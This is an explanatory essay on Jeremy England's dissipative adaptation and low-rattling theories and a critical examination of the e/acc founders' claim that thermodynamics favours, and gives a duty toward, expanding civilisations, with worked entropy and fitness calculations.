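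The hypothesis of dissipative adaptation adds a claim about how matter will be arranged. How much work a system can absorb depends on its arrangement. A swing absorbs more energy from pushes that match its natural rhythm, and a collection of molecules has many such rhythms, which change as the molecules rearrange themselves. If a drive reliably carries the molecules into an arrangement that they would hardly ever reach without it and hardly ever leave, they must have dissipated a good deal of work on the way. At some point, then, they were probably arranged in a way that let them absorb work from the drive well. England expects the final arrangement to carry traces of this, much as an animal's body carries traces of what helped its ancestors survive.

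Natural selection is one way for this to happen, since living things dissipate energy when they reproduce. But unlike Lotka's principle, which concerned organisms competing for energy, the hypothesis does not require anything to reproduce, so it could apply to sand dunes or snowflakes.

Dissipative adaptation concerns a system's past, and a system that has dissipated a lot of energy may dissipate very little later. Perunov and his co-authors gave the example of a wine glass that vibrates in time with a singer's note until it shatters. The glass absorbs energy unusually well just before it breaks, but the shards absorb much less. Perunov and his co-authors expected dissipation to keep rising in cases of positive feedback, such as self-replication, but acknowledged that it might fall in other systems.

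They had been less guarded in a 2014 draft of the paper, where they wrote that they were justified in saying a driven system becomes better adapted to its drive over time. They left that sentence out of the published version and added the passage about the glass.

England had expressed similar reservations in 2015, in a paper that presented the hypothesis to researchers who build materials from very small parts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes him as writing that it "should seem like too simple an idea to be true". The argument assumes that a large and varied set of arrangements would be equally easy to reach from the same starting point. England called this step speculative and said that researchers would have to test it in particular systems. If the most dissipative arrangements are usually also the hardest to reach, there may be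 no overall tendency to reach them.

He also noted that dissipation rates need not rise over time. When a drive is weak, a system settles into the steady state that produces entropy at the lowest rate its circumstances allow. The chemist Ilya Prigogine had established this decades earlier. England's hypothesis is compatible with this result because it requires only some extra dissipation before the system reaches that state.

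### Simulated chemistry

In 2017 England and his colleagues published two computer simulations designed to look for the effect. Jordan Horowitz and England simulated a mixture of 25 chemicals that reacted according to randomly chosen rules. An outside source of energy could push some of the reactions strongly, but only at rare combinations of concentrations. Many mixtures settled near equilibrium. Others reached one of the rare combinations more often than chance would explain, and drew energy at close to the maximum rate.

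Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England studied particles that jostled in a fluid and could form and break bonds, while a force pushed them back and forth at a fixed frequency. *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* reports that structures emerged whose natural frequency matched that of the force. The extra work these structures absorbed stabilised them. When the researchers changed the frequency of the force, the peak in the particles' response moved with it. The particles did not reproduce, so natural selection cannot explain the match.

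England had predicted this pattern, and *Quanta Magazine* described the work as "First Support for a Physics Theory of Life". The support comes from simplified systems that the theory's proponents designed. It shows that driven matter can tune itself to a source of energy without natural selection, but not how often real matter does so. In Horowitz and England's mixtures, the tuning was far from universal, even though a strong source of energy was always available.

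Some physical experiments also fit the theory, although the people who ran them were not testing it. England cited one in which 40 metal beads in oil, under a high voltage, gathered into branching chains that dissipated energy faster than their random starting arrangement had. In another, silver nanoparticles clumped together under laser light, and the colour the clumps absorbed best shifted towards the laser's. He thought the silver result could count as tentative support. The bead result also fits a simpler explanation, because the chains lowered the electrical resistance and let more current flow.

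### Do living things work better when they dissipate more?

In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) found cases in each of three standard biological models where performance got worse as dissipation rose. If there were a general link between dissipation and success, it should be easiest to find inside living cells, where evolution has had billions of years to exploit it.

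The first model was of kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo through the cell and runs on a fuel called ATP. The physicists Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes used measured reaction rates and varied the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimoles per litre, a typical range for a cell. Kinesin was most efficient at about 3.5 millimoles per litre. With more ATP, it dissipated more energy but turned a smaller share of the fuel's energy into pulling.

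For the second, they simulated a chemical reaction that oscillates, like the daily clocks in our cells, and varied how reversible some of its steps were. The oscillations were most regular at an intermediate setting, and some settings with more dissipation made them less regular. The third was the kind of feedback loop that lets a sense organ get used to a constant stimulus. Its accuracy had no consistent relationship with its dissipation.

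Baiesi and Maes explained these results by splitting the rate of each molecular step into two factors. For a step from x to y,

rate = ψ × exp(s / 2),

where s is the entropy that the step releases into the surroundings, in units of k. The reverse step has the same ψ, but s changes sign. Dividing one rate by the other therefore gives exp(s), which is Crooks's relation for a single step, and ψ disappears. But ψ determines how busy the route between x and y is, and a drive can change it.

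They illustrated this with a walker who is pushed to the right along a line and gets caught on obstacles. The harder the push, the more badly the walker gets caught. If ψ falls with the strength of the push E as exp(−E/2)/E, the walker's average speed is proportional to (1 − exp(−E))/E and its dissipation to 1 − exp(−E). When E goes from 1 to 10, dissipation rises by 58 per cent, but the speed falls by 84 per cent. Someone who looked only at dissipation would expect the harder push to move the walker further.

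Baiesi and Maes cite England's papers among many that emphasise entropy production, but their examples do not refute his equation, because they tested whether living processes work better with more dissipation, while he asked which outcomes are likely. His equation also allows for the effects they describe, since R depends on how easily a system can move between states. Their results do rule out the inference that because living things dissipate energy, dissipating more is better for them.

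Researchers are still working out how the efficiency of self-organising systems depends on how strongly they are driven. *The thermodynamic efficiency of coupled chaotic dissipative structures* (2026) describes an earlier model in which efficiency generally rose with a stronger drive but dropped abruptly when the motion became chaotic. The paper examines whether the concept of efficiency can be extended from one such structure to a network of them. It gives another reason to doubt that driving a system harder always makes it more efficient, though it does not test England's hypothesis.

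### Low rattling

By 2021 Pavel Chvykov, England and seven colleagues had published a different way to predict where a driven system would end up. Their *Science* paper, *Low rattling*, also reported an experiment on small robots.

Rattling measures how violently and unpredictably a system moves when the drive acts on it in a given arrangement. Sand on a vibrating metal plate shows the idea. The grains bounce away from the parts that shake hard and collect along the lines that stay nearly still, though nothing attracts them there. In the same way, a driven system quickly leaves arrangements in which it rattles a lot and lingers in those where it rattles little. The approximate rule is

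p(q) ∝ exp(−γ R(q)), with R(q) = ½ ln det C(q).

Here p(q) is the share of time that the system spends in arrangement q, and R(q) is its rattling there (not the R of the 2016 equation). C(q) is a table of how much each of the system's velocities varies and how much they vary together, and its determinant, det C, combines these into one number. The constant γ is usually close to 1. If γ is exactly 1 and the system shakes twice as hard in one arrangement as in another, but only in a single direction, it spends half as much time in the first. If it shakes twice as hard in each of nine independent directions, it spends 1/512 as much time there.

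Three robots on a table have nine such directions, because each can move in two dimensions and turn. Each robot in the experiment had two flapping arms and could barely move alone, but the robots pushed one another around inside a ring. Their motion often looked random, but when their arms flapped in a regular pattern, they kept falling into a few orderly "dances", which were arrangements with low rattling. The researchers could change which dances appeared by changing the flapping pattern, and the order faded when they made the flapping more random.

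Unlike the earlier simulations, this test used physical objects, and the researchers could measure rattling separately from how often each arrangement occurred. But three robots in a ring are a small system, and the rule assumes motion so complicated that it looks largely random, so it can fail where the motion is simpler.

The new rule also changed what England's theory predicts about energy. A system can have low rattling because it absorbs little work from the drive, like sand on the still parts of the plate. It can also have low rattling while absorbing a lot of work, if it moves in a regular way, as the dancing robots do. Under the low-rattling rule, both kinds of arrangement can last, and the energy each one dissipates is not enough to predict which will be more common.

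## The e/acc argument from physics to a duty to expand, 2022

Verdon and Bayeslord published the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. England had already proposed the low-rattling rule, but the founders of e/acc relied on his older hypothesis and stated it more strongly than he had. In the 2026 interview with Hsu, Verdon recalled writing down the principles in his last two weeks of holiday before he started his computing company, Extropic. The notes are a list of short points that the founders call "quickly put together", so a reader has to put the argument in order before testing it. It has five main steps.

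| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy | Physics, overstated |
| 2 | Evolution is a special case of this | Physics and biology, loosely joined |
| 3 | Intelligence speeds the process up by finding patterns that help to obtain resources | Biology, true of some species |
| 4 | Firms and states are larger organisms, and capitalism is a form of intelligence | Analogy |
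| 5 | People should help the process to accelerate | Value judgement |

The founders attribute the first claim to the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates separate results. Crooks and the physicist Christopher Jarzynski proved relations that hold far from equilibrium, while the fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result about systems close to equilibrium. The founders' inference is a more serious mistake. Crooks's exponential compares a path only with its own reverse, so it doesn't show that the more dissipative of two futures is more likely, and in England's equation other terms can outweigh dissipation.

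The founders add that matter rearranges itself to serve the "preservation and replication of its unique phase of matter". England's theory doesn't explain that. A candle flame dissipates energy but does nothing to replace its wick, whereas a bacterium uses part of its energy to repair itself. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) grants that driven systems tend to dissipate work ever more effectively, which is more than England claimed. But it finds nothing in his theory to explain how a system's activity comes to preserve the conditions the system needs to survive.

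Evolution is a special case of the principle only in a loose sense. Arithmetic alone explains why types that copy themselves faster become more common. Natural selection also requires offspring to inherit the traits that set their parents apart, which thermodynamics doesn't guarantee. According to *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, no universal rule connects the energy a replicator dissipates with how fast it multiplies.

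The claim about intelligence is more plausible, since an animal can learn in an afternoon a behavior that would take many generations to evolve. But a human brain uses about 20 of the 100 watts that a resting adult gives off, and bacteria and plants thrive without one, so intelligence is an advantage only where its benefits outweigh the energy it uses.

The argument turns to analogy when it reaches firms and states. The founders call them "meta-organisms" that compete for resources inside a larger organism, our civilisation, and say that resources typically go to those that are useful to the whole. Markets often work that way, but a factory that poisons a river can grow at everyone else's expense. Similarly, cancer cells are very good at capturing energy and replicating, but they kill the organism they live in.

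### Utility, growth and the light of consciousness

No physical quantity measures what is worth having, so the value in the argument's conclusion has to come from other words. The main text of the *Notes* uses "utility" nine times without defining it. In the opening point, utility is something that matter extracts from its surroundings along with energy. Soon afterwards it means usefulness, as when patterns have "utility towards acquiring more resources". When the founders explain e/acc's aims, they describe civilisations converting free energy into utility "at grander and grander scales", which makes utility the purpose of using the energy.

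An economist would take "utility" to mean the satisfaction of people's preferences, and a utilitarian would take it to mean welfare. Turning starlight into utility sounds good in both senses, but nothing earlier in the argument shows that capturing energy satisfies preferences or increases welfare. If utility means usefulness for acquiring resources, the earlier steps do support the claim. But then civilisation captures energy in order to capture more energy, and we still don't know why that is good.

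"Growth" has a similar double use. Another founding text, which Lex Fridman read aloud on his podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, December 2023), lists "human flourishing" among e/acc's goals and treats growth in population and wealth as the means to it. Yet Mother Jones quotes a post in which Verdon called giving to charity a waste because a charity is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation". The reason he gave Fridman was that a nonprofit stops doing its job when the money runs out. That is a fair worry about a charity that has to provide a service for ever, but not about one that vaccinates a million children and then closes, unless growth matters more than what an organisation does.

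The founders also write of spreading "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, treating consciousness and intelligence as one thing. But we can test for intelligence by seeing what a system can do, whereas consciousness is a matter of whether it feels anything. The word "light" suggests something precious that could go out. Verdon told Hsu that lifelike matter is extremely rare and extremely precious, but we can use physics to confirm only that it is rare. Rarity doesn't make something worth spreading through the galaxy, as the example of astatine, the rarest natural element in the Earth's crust, shows.

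### Is entropy the goal?

Some statements by e/acc's founders suggest that the movement aims for as much entropy as possible. The *Notes* describe having more entities that produce entropy faster as "more optimal", although the founders themselves put those words in quotation marks and add "thermodynamically speaking". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said that "the universe wants to produce more entropy" and that people produce heat far more efficiently than a rock of similar mass.

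A bonfire produces entropy faster than either. Burning 70 kilograms of dry wood in an hour releases heat at about 300 kilowatts, some 3,000 times the rate of a resting adult. Food releases roughly the same heat in a fire as in a body, but faster, so someone who valued entropy for its own sake would have no reason to prefer people to fires.

In other passages, energy is a means of sustaining life, and entropy is a by-product. The founders want us to look for energy beyond the solar system so that life and intelligence, which they call a "very special state of matter", can continue. Near the start, they describe matter converting free energy into entropy, but in the passage about the "will of the universe", they describe civilisations converting it into utility, without mentioning entropy. On this reading, the founders can answer the reader who imagined a doctor refusing to treat cancer. They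 want to spread life, which does not commit them to approving of everything that nature does.

Verdon's interviews support a third reading, in which energy use is a sign that things are going well. He told Hsu that he wants to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", meaning how long it holds together, and that lifelike systems last by capturing free energy. He had recommended energy to Fridman as an objective measure with "not many ways to game it". But a country could double its energy use by heating empty buildings. As Verdon described it to Hsu, the Kardashev scale would exclude this waste, because it counts only energy used for the sustenance and growth of civilisation. Someone would then have to judge which uses qualify, which can't be done by measuring energy use alone.

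Near the end of the same interview, Verdon called the total intelligence of civilisation "the ultimate good". He calculates it as

intelligence = power used × intelligence per watt.

Extropic hopes to raise the second factor 10,000-fold. If it succeeded, a civilisation using 10¹³ watts could think as much as one using 10¹⁷ watts with today's machines. Only the one using more power would count as Type I on the Kardashev scale, even though the two would be equal by Verdon's own account of the ultimate good.

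The same conflict appears in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), which calls growth a physical imperative because open systems evolve to maximise the dissipation of energy. It then recommends faster progress in AI, partly because AI could radically reduce civilisation's waste heat. But if nature's tendency to dissipate energy were a reason for action, it would be a reason not to reduce waste heat.

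The by-product reading fits the *Notes* best, and the interviews add energy use as a measure of success. On this reading, the founders value lasting, intelligent and conscious life. That is a more attractive goal than entropy, but it does not follow from thermodynamics.

### Fisher's theorem and the defence of markets

The founders think that competitive markets with plenty of variety find resources better than central planners do. They call this a by-product of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. For types that copy themselves exactly in an unchanging environment, the theorem reduces to

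dm̄/dt = Var(m),

where m is a type's growth rate, m̄ is the average growth rate in the population and Var(m) is the variance, which measures how widely the rates are spread.

The founders are right that selection works faster when there is more variety to select from. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 2 per cent a year and half by 4 per cent. The average growth rate is 3 per cent and the variance is 0.01², or 0.0001, so the average rises by 0.01 of a percentage point a year as the faster-growing firms take over. If the two rates were 0 and 6 per cent, the average would still start at 3 per cent but would rise nine times as fast.

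But selection also uses up variety. In the first example, the faster firms make up about 88 per cent of the industry after a century, and the average then rises less than half as fast as at first. The theorem doesn't explain where new variety comes from. A market may supply it, or one company may buy up its rivals and reduce variety further.

Fisher's full theorem is also narrower than the founders' summary. It counts only the variation that genes pass on in a simple additive way, so success due to luck doesn't count. It also covers only the direct effect of selection, not changes in the environment, which includes competitors. When every tree in a forest evolves to grow taller, none gets more light. Fisher knew that such changes could cancel the gain from selection, and in 1972 the geneticist George Price showed that Fisher's result has to be understood as excluding them. The theorem therefore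 doesn't guarantee that a population's average fitness will rise. Higher fitness also doesn't necessarily benefit anyone else, since a tobacco company can grow by selling more cigarettes.

Hsu put a further objection to Verdon in 2026: people worried about AI might welcome variety as long as the risk of disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because disruptive breakthroughs come from the same extremes as disasters. His reasoning works for an investor with a thousand start-ups, who can lose 900 of them and still get rich from the rest, but not for humanity, because selection needs a population and we have only one civilisation. A gamble that everyone shares adds nothing to the variance in Fisher's formula, and if it fails, there are no survivors to select. In a side note, the founders discuss "network states", communities with their own systems of government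 that would compete for members. This idea fits the theorem better, because if one community collapsed, the others could carry on.

Their better arguments against central control don't depend on Fisher. They point out that officials see only part of a complex system and have to use simple models of it, and that if a single central authority becomes corrupt, it harms the whole system. We can check these claims against the record of particular governments. Verdon told Hsu that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important, with a few broad decisions made at the top, as when the US Federal Reserve makes a single choice for the whole economy.

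### Why zombies have to lose

A measure of energy can't distinguish a conscious civilisation from an unconscious one, so the founders need another reason to expect consciousness to survive. They can't rely on human descendants to preserve it, because e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Instead, they appeal to competition, telling readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences because these would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". If this is wrong, helping the process along could bring about the loss of consciousness, which Verdon considers the worst possible outcome. Spencer similarly needed to assume that more evolved life would also be more pleasant.

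A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious one but feels nothing. Selection acts only on what beings do, so it could never favour a conscious being over its zombie counterpart, or the reverse. The founders must therefore mean that a system without consciousness would be less capable or would need more energy to do the same work.

For that to be true, consciousness has to improve performance enough to outweigh the resources it uses. It also has to be the only practical way to get the improvement, or at least the most efficient, for machines that engineers design as well as for animals that evolved. And the advantage has to appear early enough, because if unconscious systems claimed most of the stars first and could defend them, it would hardly matter that conscious ones were better in the long run.

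In the discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one commenter argued that evolution gave us consciousness because it was the shortest route to our abilities. This is a reason to think consciousness is useful to animals, but engineers often find other routes, as with airliners, which fly without flapping their wings as birds do. The same commenter doubted that fun or happiness gives much of an advantage, so the winners might be conscious without having lives worth living. Another commenter said that neither side had offered much evidence and suggested experiments.

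The *Notes* also present consciousness as "a simple phase transition" that intelligence undergoes once it is large and optimised enough. If so, there could be no highly intelligent zombies to lose the competition. The founders posit this without giving an argument. Four years later, Verdon told Hsu that whether machines are conscious was becoming a serious question. If enough intelligence guaranteed consciousness, and we knew how much was enough, we could answer that question by testing the machines' intelligence.

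### From a tendency to a duty

After describing the process, the founders say that one goal of e/acc is to "help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it". They offer no premise that connects the description to this recommendation. According to the LessWrong post *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, the main philosophical objection is that the view seems to derive an ought from an is.

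Verdon supplied the premise on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023. He said the same process "is good and we should keep it going", and called this e/acc's core thesis. With it, the argument no longer breaks Hume's rule. We still need a reason to accept the premise, and Verdon gave Fridman several.

One e/acc argument was that we have a responsibility to extend life beyond Earth because the spread of life is the process that brought us here. But we don't generally owe support to whatever caused us to exist. For example, many people were born only because a war brought their parents together, and this doesn't give them a duty to support war.

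He also compared thermodynamics to gravity, which we have to obey whether we believe in it or not. Engineers account for gravity when they build bridges and aircraft, but they don't conclude that things ought to fall. If thermodynamics is like gravity, it limits how we can reach our goals, but we still choose those goals ourselves.

Verdon's most persuasive reason was that the future might hold "something of beauty we can't even imagine today". He also cited longer lives, better health and less strain on the Earth's resources when speaking to Hsu. These are good reasons to want progress, but they don't depend on England's work on dissipation. They are also mostly about welfare, so a longtermist would accept them.

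Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) also accepts the duty without relying on e/acc's physics. Its writer, a veteran of the techno-optimist "extropian" movement of the 1990s, agrees that we should align ourselves with the will of the universe. But he suspects that we will need new physics, perhaps very different from today's, to understand how life and consciousness emerge. He must therefore accept the duty for some reason other than present physics' account of life.

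By 2026 Verdon had put more weight on persistence. He told Hsu that pleasure and pain are "biased and noisy" estimates of how likely we are to last, so we should maximise persistence directly. He is right that pleasure can mislead, but a utilitarian can explain what is wrong with slot machines, one of his examples, by the misery they cause later. The goal of persistence can't explain why a nurse should give morphine to a patient who will die tomorrow whatever anyone does, and whose pain still matters though it is no longer useful as a warning.

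It is also unclear what has to persist. Verdon acknowledges that a species that never changes will eventually die out, but one that changes quickly loses "mutual information" with what it used to be, so we can infer less and less about the descendant from the original. If humans turned into machines that had nothing in common with them except ancestry, we could say either that civilisation had lasted or that another had replaced it. We would have to decide how much change still counts as survival, since physics can only measure how much has occurred.

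### Do the values that survive become right?

Verdon answered the is-ought objection in a Twitter thread. He first claimed that we can derive what ought to be from the equations of thermodynamics, using "what ought to be" to mean what is probable. He then admitted that he was confusing the two meanings on purpose, and offered a more serious argument. What we think we ought to do depends on our values, which we get from our culture. Cultures compete, and the value systems that survive will be those that help the people who hold them grow. That competition is itself a result of dissipative adaptation, so in the long run what people believe they ought to do will converge with what thermodynamics favours.

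This is a prediction about which values people will hold, and it could be correct without showing that those values are right. The Shakers, an American religious sect, believed in celibacy, pacifism and the equality of men and women. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have almost none today. Celibacy helps to explain their decline, but the decline is not evidence that they were wrong about equality or pacifism.

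The prediction is doubtful too. An idea can spread by winning new believers, even if its existing believers don't have more children or get richer. Christian and Buddhist monks took vows of poverty and chastity, yet monasticism spread across continents for centuries. Verdon complained to Hsu that pessimism about AI had a near monopoly in part of the San Francisco Bay Area. If success made a value system right, the pessimists' values would have been right in that area. He could reply that the pessimists will eventually lose, but nobody can know now which values will survive, so we can't use this standard to decide what to do.

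Explaining where our values come from can also weaken our confidence in them. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if natural selection shaped our moral attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to match moral truths that exist independently of us. She concluded that there are no such truths and that what is valuable depends on what we value. The same doubt applies to a love of growth, if people have it only because growing cultures outnumbered the rest.

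Verdon could agree with her, and this may be the best way to defend his thread. Whether the surviving values are right would then not be a further question. But e/acc would have to give up its claim to be more objective than its rivals, because its supporters could tell longtermists that their values will disappear but not that they are mistaken.

### If expansion is assured, why help?

The founders describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and trying to bring its end point closer. In 2026 Verdon told Hsu that progress is inevitable. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* accuses the movement of subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative "framed as inevitable". The framing also causes trouble for e/acc's own argument. If expansion is worth V, and our help raises its probability from p to q, the expected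 benefit of helping is

(q − p) × V.

If expansion is certain anyway, its probability p is already 1 and our help adds nothing. We therefore have less reason to help bring expansion about as we become more confident that it will happen anyway.

Verdon doesn't always treat the outcome as certain. He told Fridman that his claim is statistical and that "we're not on stiff rails". He believes optimism is partly self-fulfilling, because people who expect a better future work to build it. He also described to Hsu a future in which a world government restricts AI, progress stalls and an asteroid wipes everyone out. If that can happen, physics doesn't guarantee that we will expand, and at most makes it likely that someone somewhere will.

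The best answer available to e/acc is that even if expansion is assured, its timing and participants are not. Marx, who also expected history to reach a particular destination, addressed timing in the preface to *Capital* (1867), where he wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". Verdon addresses participation when he warns that those who refuse to climb the Kardashev scale will be left behind.

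This gives people something to do, but speed alone matters little by e/acc's own measure. Bostrom's arithmetic on speed and safety applies to joules as well as lives, so someone who wants to capture the most energy over the whole future should care far more about whether expansion happens than about when.

The appeal to participants has a different weakness, as it only gives a reason to people who care especially about their own descendants and ideas. Verdon told Hsu that if you want to be part of the future, you should "lean in" by building technology that helps your family, your company or whatever else you want to last. But the free energy gets captured no matter who does it, and in the same interview Verdon recommended being impartial about which forms of life persist. The *Notes* go further and call a permanent attachment to the human form "overly restrictive". Anyone who took that advice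 would have no reason to mind if other forms of life lasted instead of their own descendants and ideas.

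## Whether physics favours expanding civilisations, debated since 2023

If matter tends to organise itself into ever larger civilisations, e/acc is at least a good forecast, even though physics can't give anyone a duty to spread life. Verdon predicted such growth on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023. He said that configurations of matter that are better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat are "exponentially more likely", so we should statistically expect a grander future.

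In the same interview, he described thermodynamics as the physics of the middle scales, between the atom and the cosmos, which include proteins, liquids and gases. England's simulations and robots are also at these scales, but e/acc's argument works only if the claim holds for planets and galaxies.

Verdon told Fridman that people give off more heat than a rock of similar mass, which is true if the rock is in the shade. At noon in full sun, a dark 70-kilogram rock absorbs and gives off around 90 watts, about as much as a resting adult. People give off more than the sunlit rock once we add the fuel and electricity they use, some 1,500 watts each on Ord's figure for humanity. Per kilogram, a resting person gives off about 7,000 times as much heat as the Sun. But a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off nearly 900 times as much per kilogram as the person, so ranking by heat per kilogram would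 put bacteria above people.

### A tree and the ground under it

Thermodynamics is powerful because it lets us ignore details. The energy that enters a human body must either leave or stay inside, whatever the liver is doing. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* holds e/acc's principle to the same standard, so someone who knew how much sunlight a planet receives and how warm it is should be able to use the principle to predict whether life will appear there.

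The post starts with a tree in dark soil, behind an imaginary barrier that lets radiation through but no matter. The leaves turn most of the sunlight they catch into heat at once and store a little as sugar, which the tree later burns, giving off the rest. Without the tree, the soil would turn the same sunlight straight into heat. Each square metre produces entropy at a rate of roughly

(1 − a) × I / T,

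where I is the power of the sunlight, T is the temperature at which the surface gives up its heat, and a is the albedo, the share of light that the surface reflects. Take 1,000 watts of sunlight and a temperature of 293 kelvin. A tree with an albedo of 0.15 produces 2.9 joules per kelvin every second, and damp, dark soil with an albedo of 0.10 produces 3.1. The tree has no advantage.

Plants would increase entropy production on pale ground, since dry sand reflects about 40 per cent of the light and produces only 2.0 joules per kelvin of entropy. Plants also cool themselves by evaporating water, and cooler surfaces produce more entropy from each joule. In 1994 Eric Schneider and James Kay used airborne measurements from Oregon to argue that ecosystems develop in ways that dissipate more energy. An old forest absorbed about 1,000 watts per square metre and stayed near 25 °C, while a clear-cut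 absorbed about 800 and reached about 52 °C. By the formula above, the forest produced over a third more entropy.

The post is therefore wrong to treat the difference as negligible everywhere. But most of the difference came from the forest absorbing more light, and a sheet of black plastic would absorb even more. The part that came from the forest staying cool shrinks once the heat from both surfaces mixes into the same atmosphere.

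The post's writer also suggests that England's equation favours bare ground. Other things being equal, the more likely outcome is the one that could more easily turn back into a seed, and a rotten seed is closer to a seed than a whole tree is. This is a guess, since nobody can calculate either probability. The answer also depends on how long we wait. Foresters know without the equation that a healthy seed in good soil may well be a tree after fifty years, and that a tree that can't reproduce will be dead after five thousand.

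### A living planet and a dead one

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly ten thousand times the power that people use. Much of that power comes from coal and oil, which release solar energy that plants stored long ago. Nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in their fuel for far longer, but people first built them in the 1940s, so they can't explain why life arose.

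The post concludes that a planet's dissipation is the same whether or not sunlight passes through a food chain before becoming heat. Its example is Mercury, which has no life. Mercury is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, so it intercepts almost exactly as much sunlight.

The comparison leaves out albedo. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of its sunlight and Mercury less than 10 per cent, so Mercury absorbs some 30 per cent more. But Mercury's day side is hundreds of degrees hotter than Earth, and hotter radiation carries less entropy per joule. When both effects are included, Mercury produces about 60 per cent as much entropy as Earth. Distance from the Sun accounts for most of the difference, though an e/acc supporter might credit it to life.

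A fairer test would compare two versions of the same planet. Because a planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, its entropy production rises roughly as

(1 − a)^(3/4).

If life lowered Earth's albedo from 0.30 to 0.25, entropy production would rise by about 5 per cent. But life can push the albedo either way, since forests darken deserts and snowfields while marine plankton emit a sulphur gas that helps form bright clouds. Covering the planet in soot would raise entropy production by up to 30 per cent. Even a lasting increase wouldn't make the darker planet a more likely outcome under England's equation, because perfectly steady dissipation cancels out.

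In 2010 the biologist Tyler Volk and the atmospheric scientist Olivier Pauluis argued that how a system produces entropy matters more than how much it produces. They were responding to the hypothesis that systems far from equilibrium settle into the state that produces entropy fastest. Their main example compared a dry atmosphere with a humid one. The two can produce entropy at the same rate, but in dry air most of it comes from friction in the wind. In humid air, much of it comes instead from evaporation, the mixing of vapour with drier air and the drag on falling raindrops, which leaves less energy for the wind. Knowing the total is therefore not enough to tell what the weather is like. Volk and Pauluis also argued that living things can evolve in ways that raise or lower a system's entropy production.

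### Light that would have missed every planet

E/acc has a better case away from planets. Only about four billionths of the Sun's light strikes any planet, and most of the rest may travel for billions of years without hitting anything. If a civilisation surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson swarm) and gave off its waste heat at 300 kelvin, the outgoing infrared would carry nearly twenty times as much entropy as the sunlight did. The civilisation would therefore greatly speed up dissipation. The planet test doesn't capture this because a planet absorbs its share of light whether or not anyone lives there.

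But dust clouds around many newborn stars also absorb most of their light and re-emit it as infrared, and they do so naturally. Whether a swarm gets built around a particular star depends on whether life starts there, becomes intelligent and survives long enough. Anyone using England's equation would have to supply those details.

The equation doesn't apply to the universe as a whole because, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* concludes that only ordinary thermodynamics is left, under which the universe uses up its free energy and cools. The paper suggests that a physicist might treat dark energy, which makes the expansion of space accelerate, as an outside force, but leaves that calculation to others.

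Verdon could reply that his argument doesn't need a drive across the whole universe, because every planet near a star has one. That is fair, but it means giving up the idea that the universe itself has a bias. We would have to consider each planet separately, and on many of them nothing may happen.

The post also argues that if living states are easy to leave and almost impossible to get back to, they will never dominate before the free energy runs out. To show how long a reversal can take, it uses the example of two bacteria merging back into one. Based on England's figure for the heat that *E. coli* releases, the wait in seconds is a number with about 150 billion digits.

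This illustration proves less than it seems to. The heat sets only an upper limit on the wait, though England's estimate of how fast protein bonds break still gives a number with about 23 billion digits. More importantly, life doesn't have to begin by reversing the steps of a bacterium's growth or death. It can arise from dead matter by any route that works, and on Earth it did so within about a billion years. Nobody knows whether that was typical or a fluke, so the argument from time doesn't settle the matter for either side.

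### Where the universe keeps its entropy

The astronomers Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver published a budget of the universe's entropy in 2010. These are their estimates, rounded to powers of ten and given in units of Boltzmann's constant, k.

| Component | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Cosmic event horizon | 10¹²² |
| Supermassive black holes | 10¹⁰³ |
| Smaller black holes | 10⁹⁶ to 10⁹⁸ |
| Light, mostly left over from the Big Bang | 10⁸⁸ |
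| Neutrinos | 10⁸⁸ |
| Dark matter | 10⁸⁶ |
| Gas and dust between stars and galaxies | 10⁸⁰ |
| Stars | 10⁷⁸ |

The cosmic event horizon is the boundary beyond which nothing happening now can ever affect us. Physicists assign it an entropy by the same reasoning they use for black holes. Living things contribute too little to the total to be listed separately. According to the LessWrong post, *E. coli* would need 223 generations of doubling to produce as much entropy as the stars contain. That would take about three days, and by then the bacteria would weigh roughly as much as all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

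The budget shows where entropy is now, not how fast anything produces it. Stars come last partly because they radiate their entropy away as light. So ordinary matter's low ranking doesn't by itself prove that a civilisation would produce little entropy. That depends on how much entropy it could produce from a given amount of matter.

When a mass m falls into a much larger black hole, the hole's entropy rises by

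ΔS = mc² / T,

where c is the speed of light and T is the temperature of the hole, which is lower for heavier holes. A black hole of ten solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ kelvin, hundreds of millions of times colder than the background radiation in space.

| What happens to one kilogram | Entropy produced (joules per kelvin) |
|---|---|
| Bacteria turn nutrients into a kilogram of bacteria | 5 × 10³ |
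| Someone burns a kilogram of sugar at room temperature | 6 × 10⁴ |
| A civilisation converts all of it to energy and radiates that at 2.73 K | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| It falls into a black hole of ten solar masses | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| It falls into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way | 6 × 10³⁰ |

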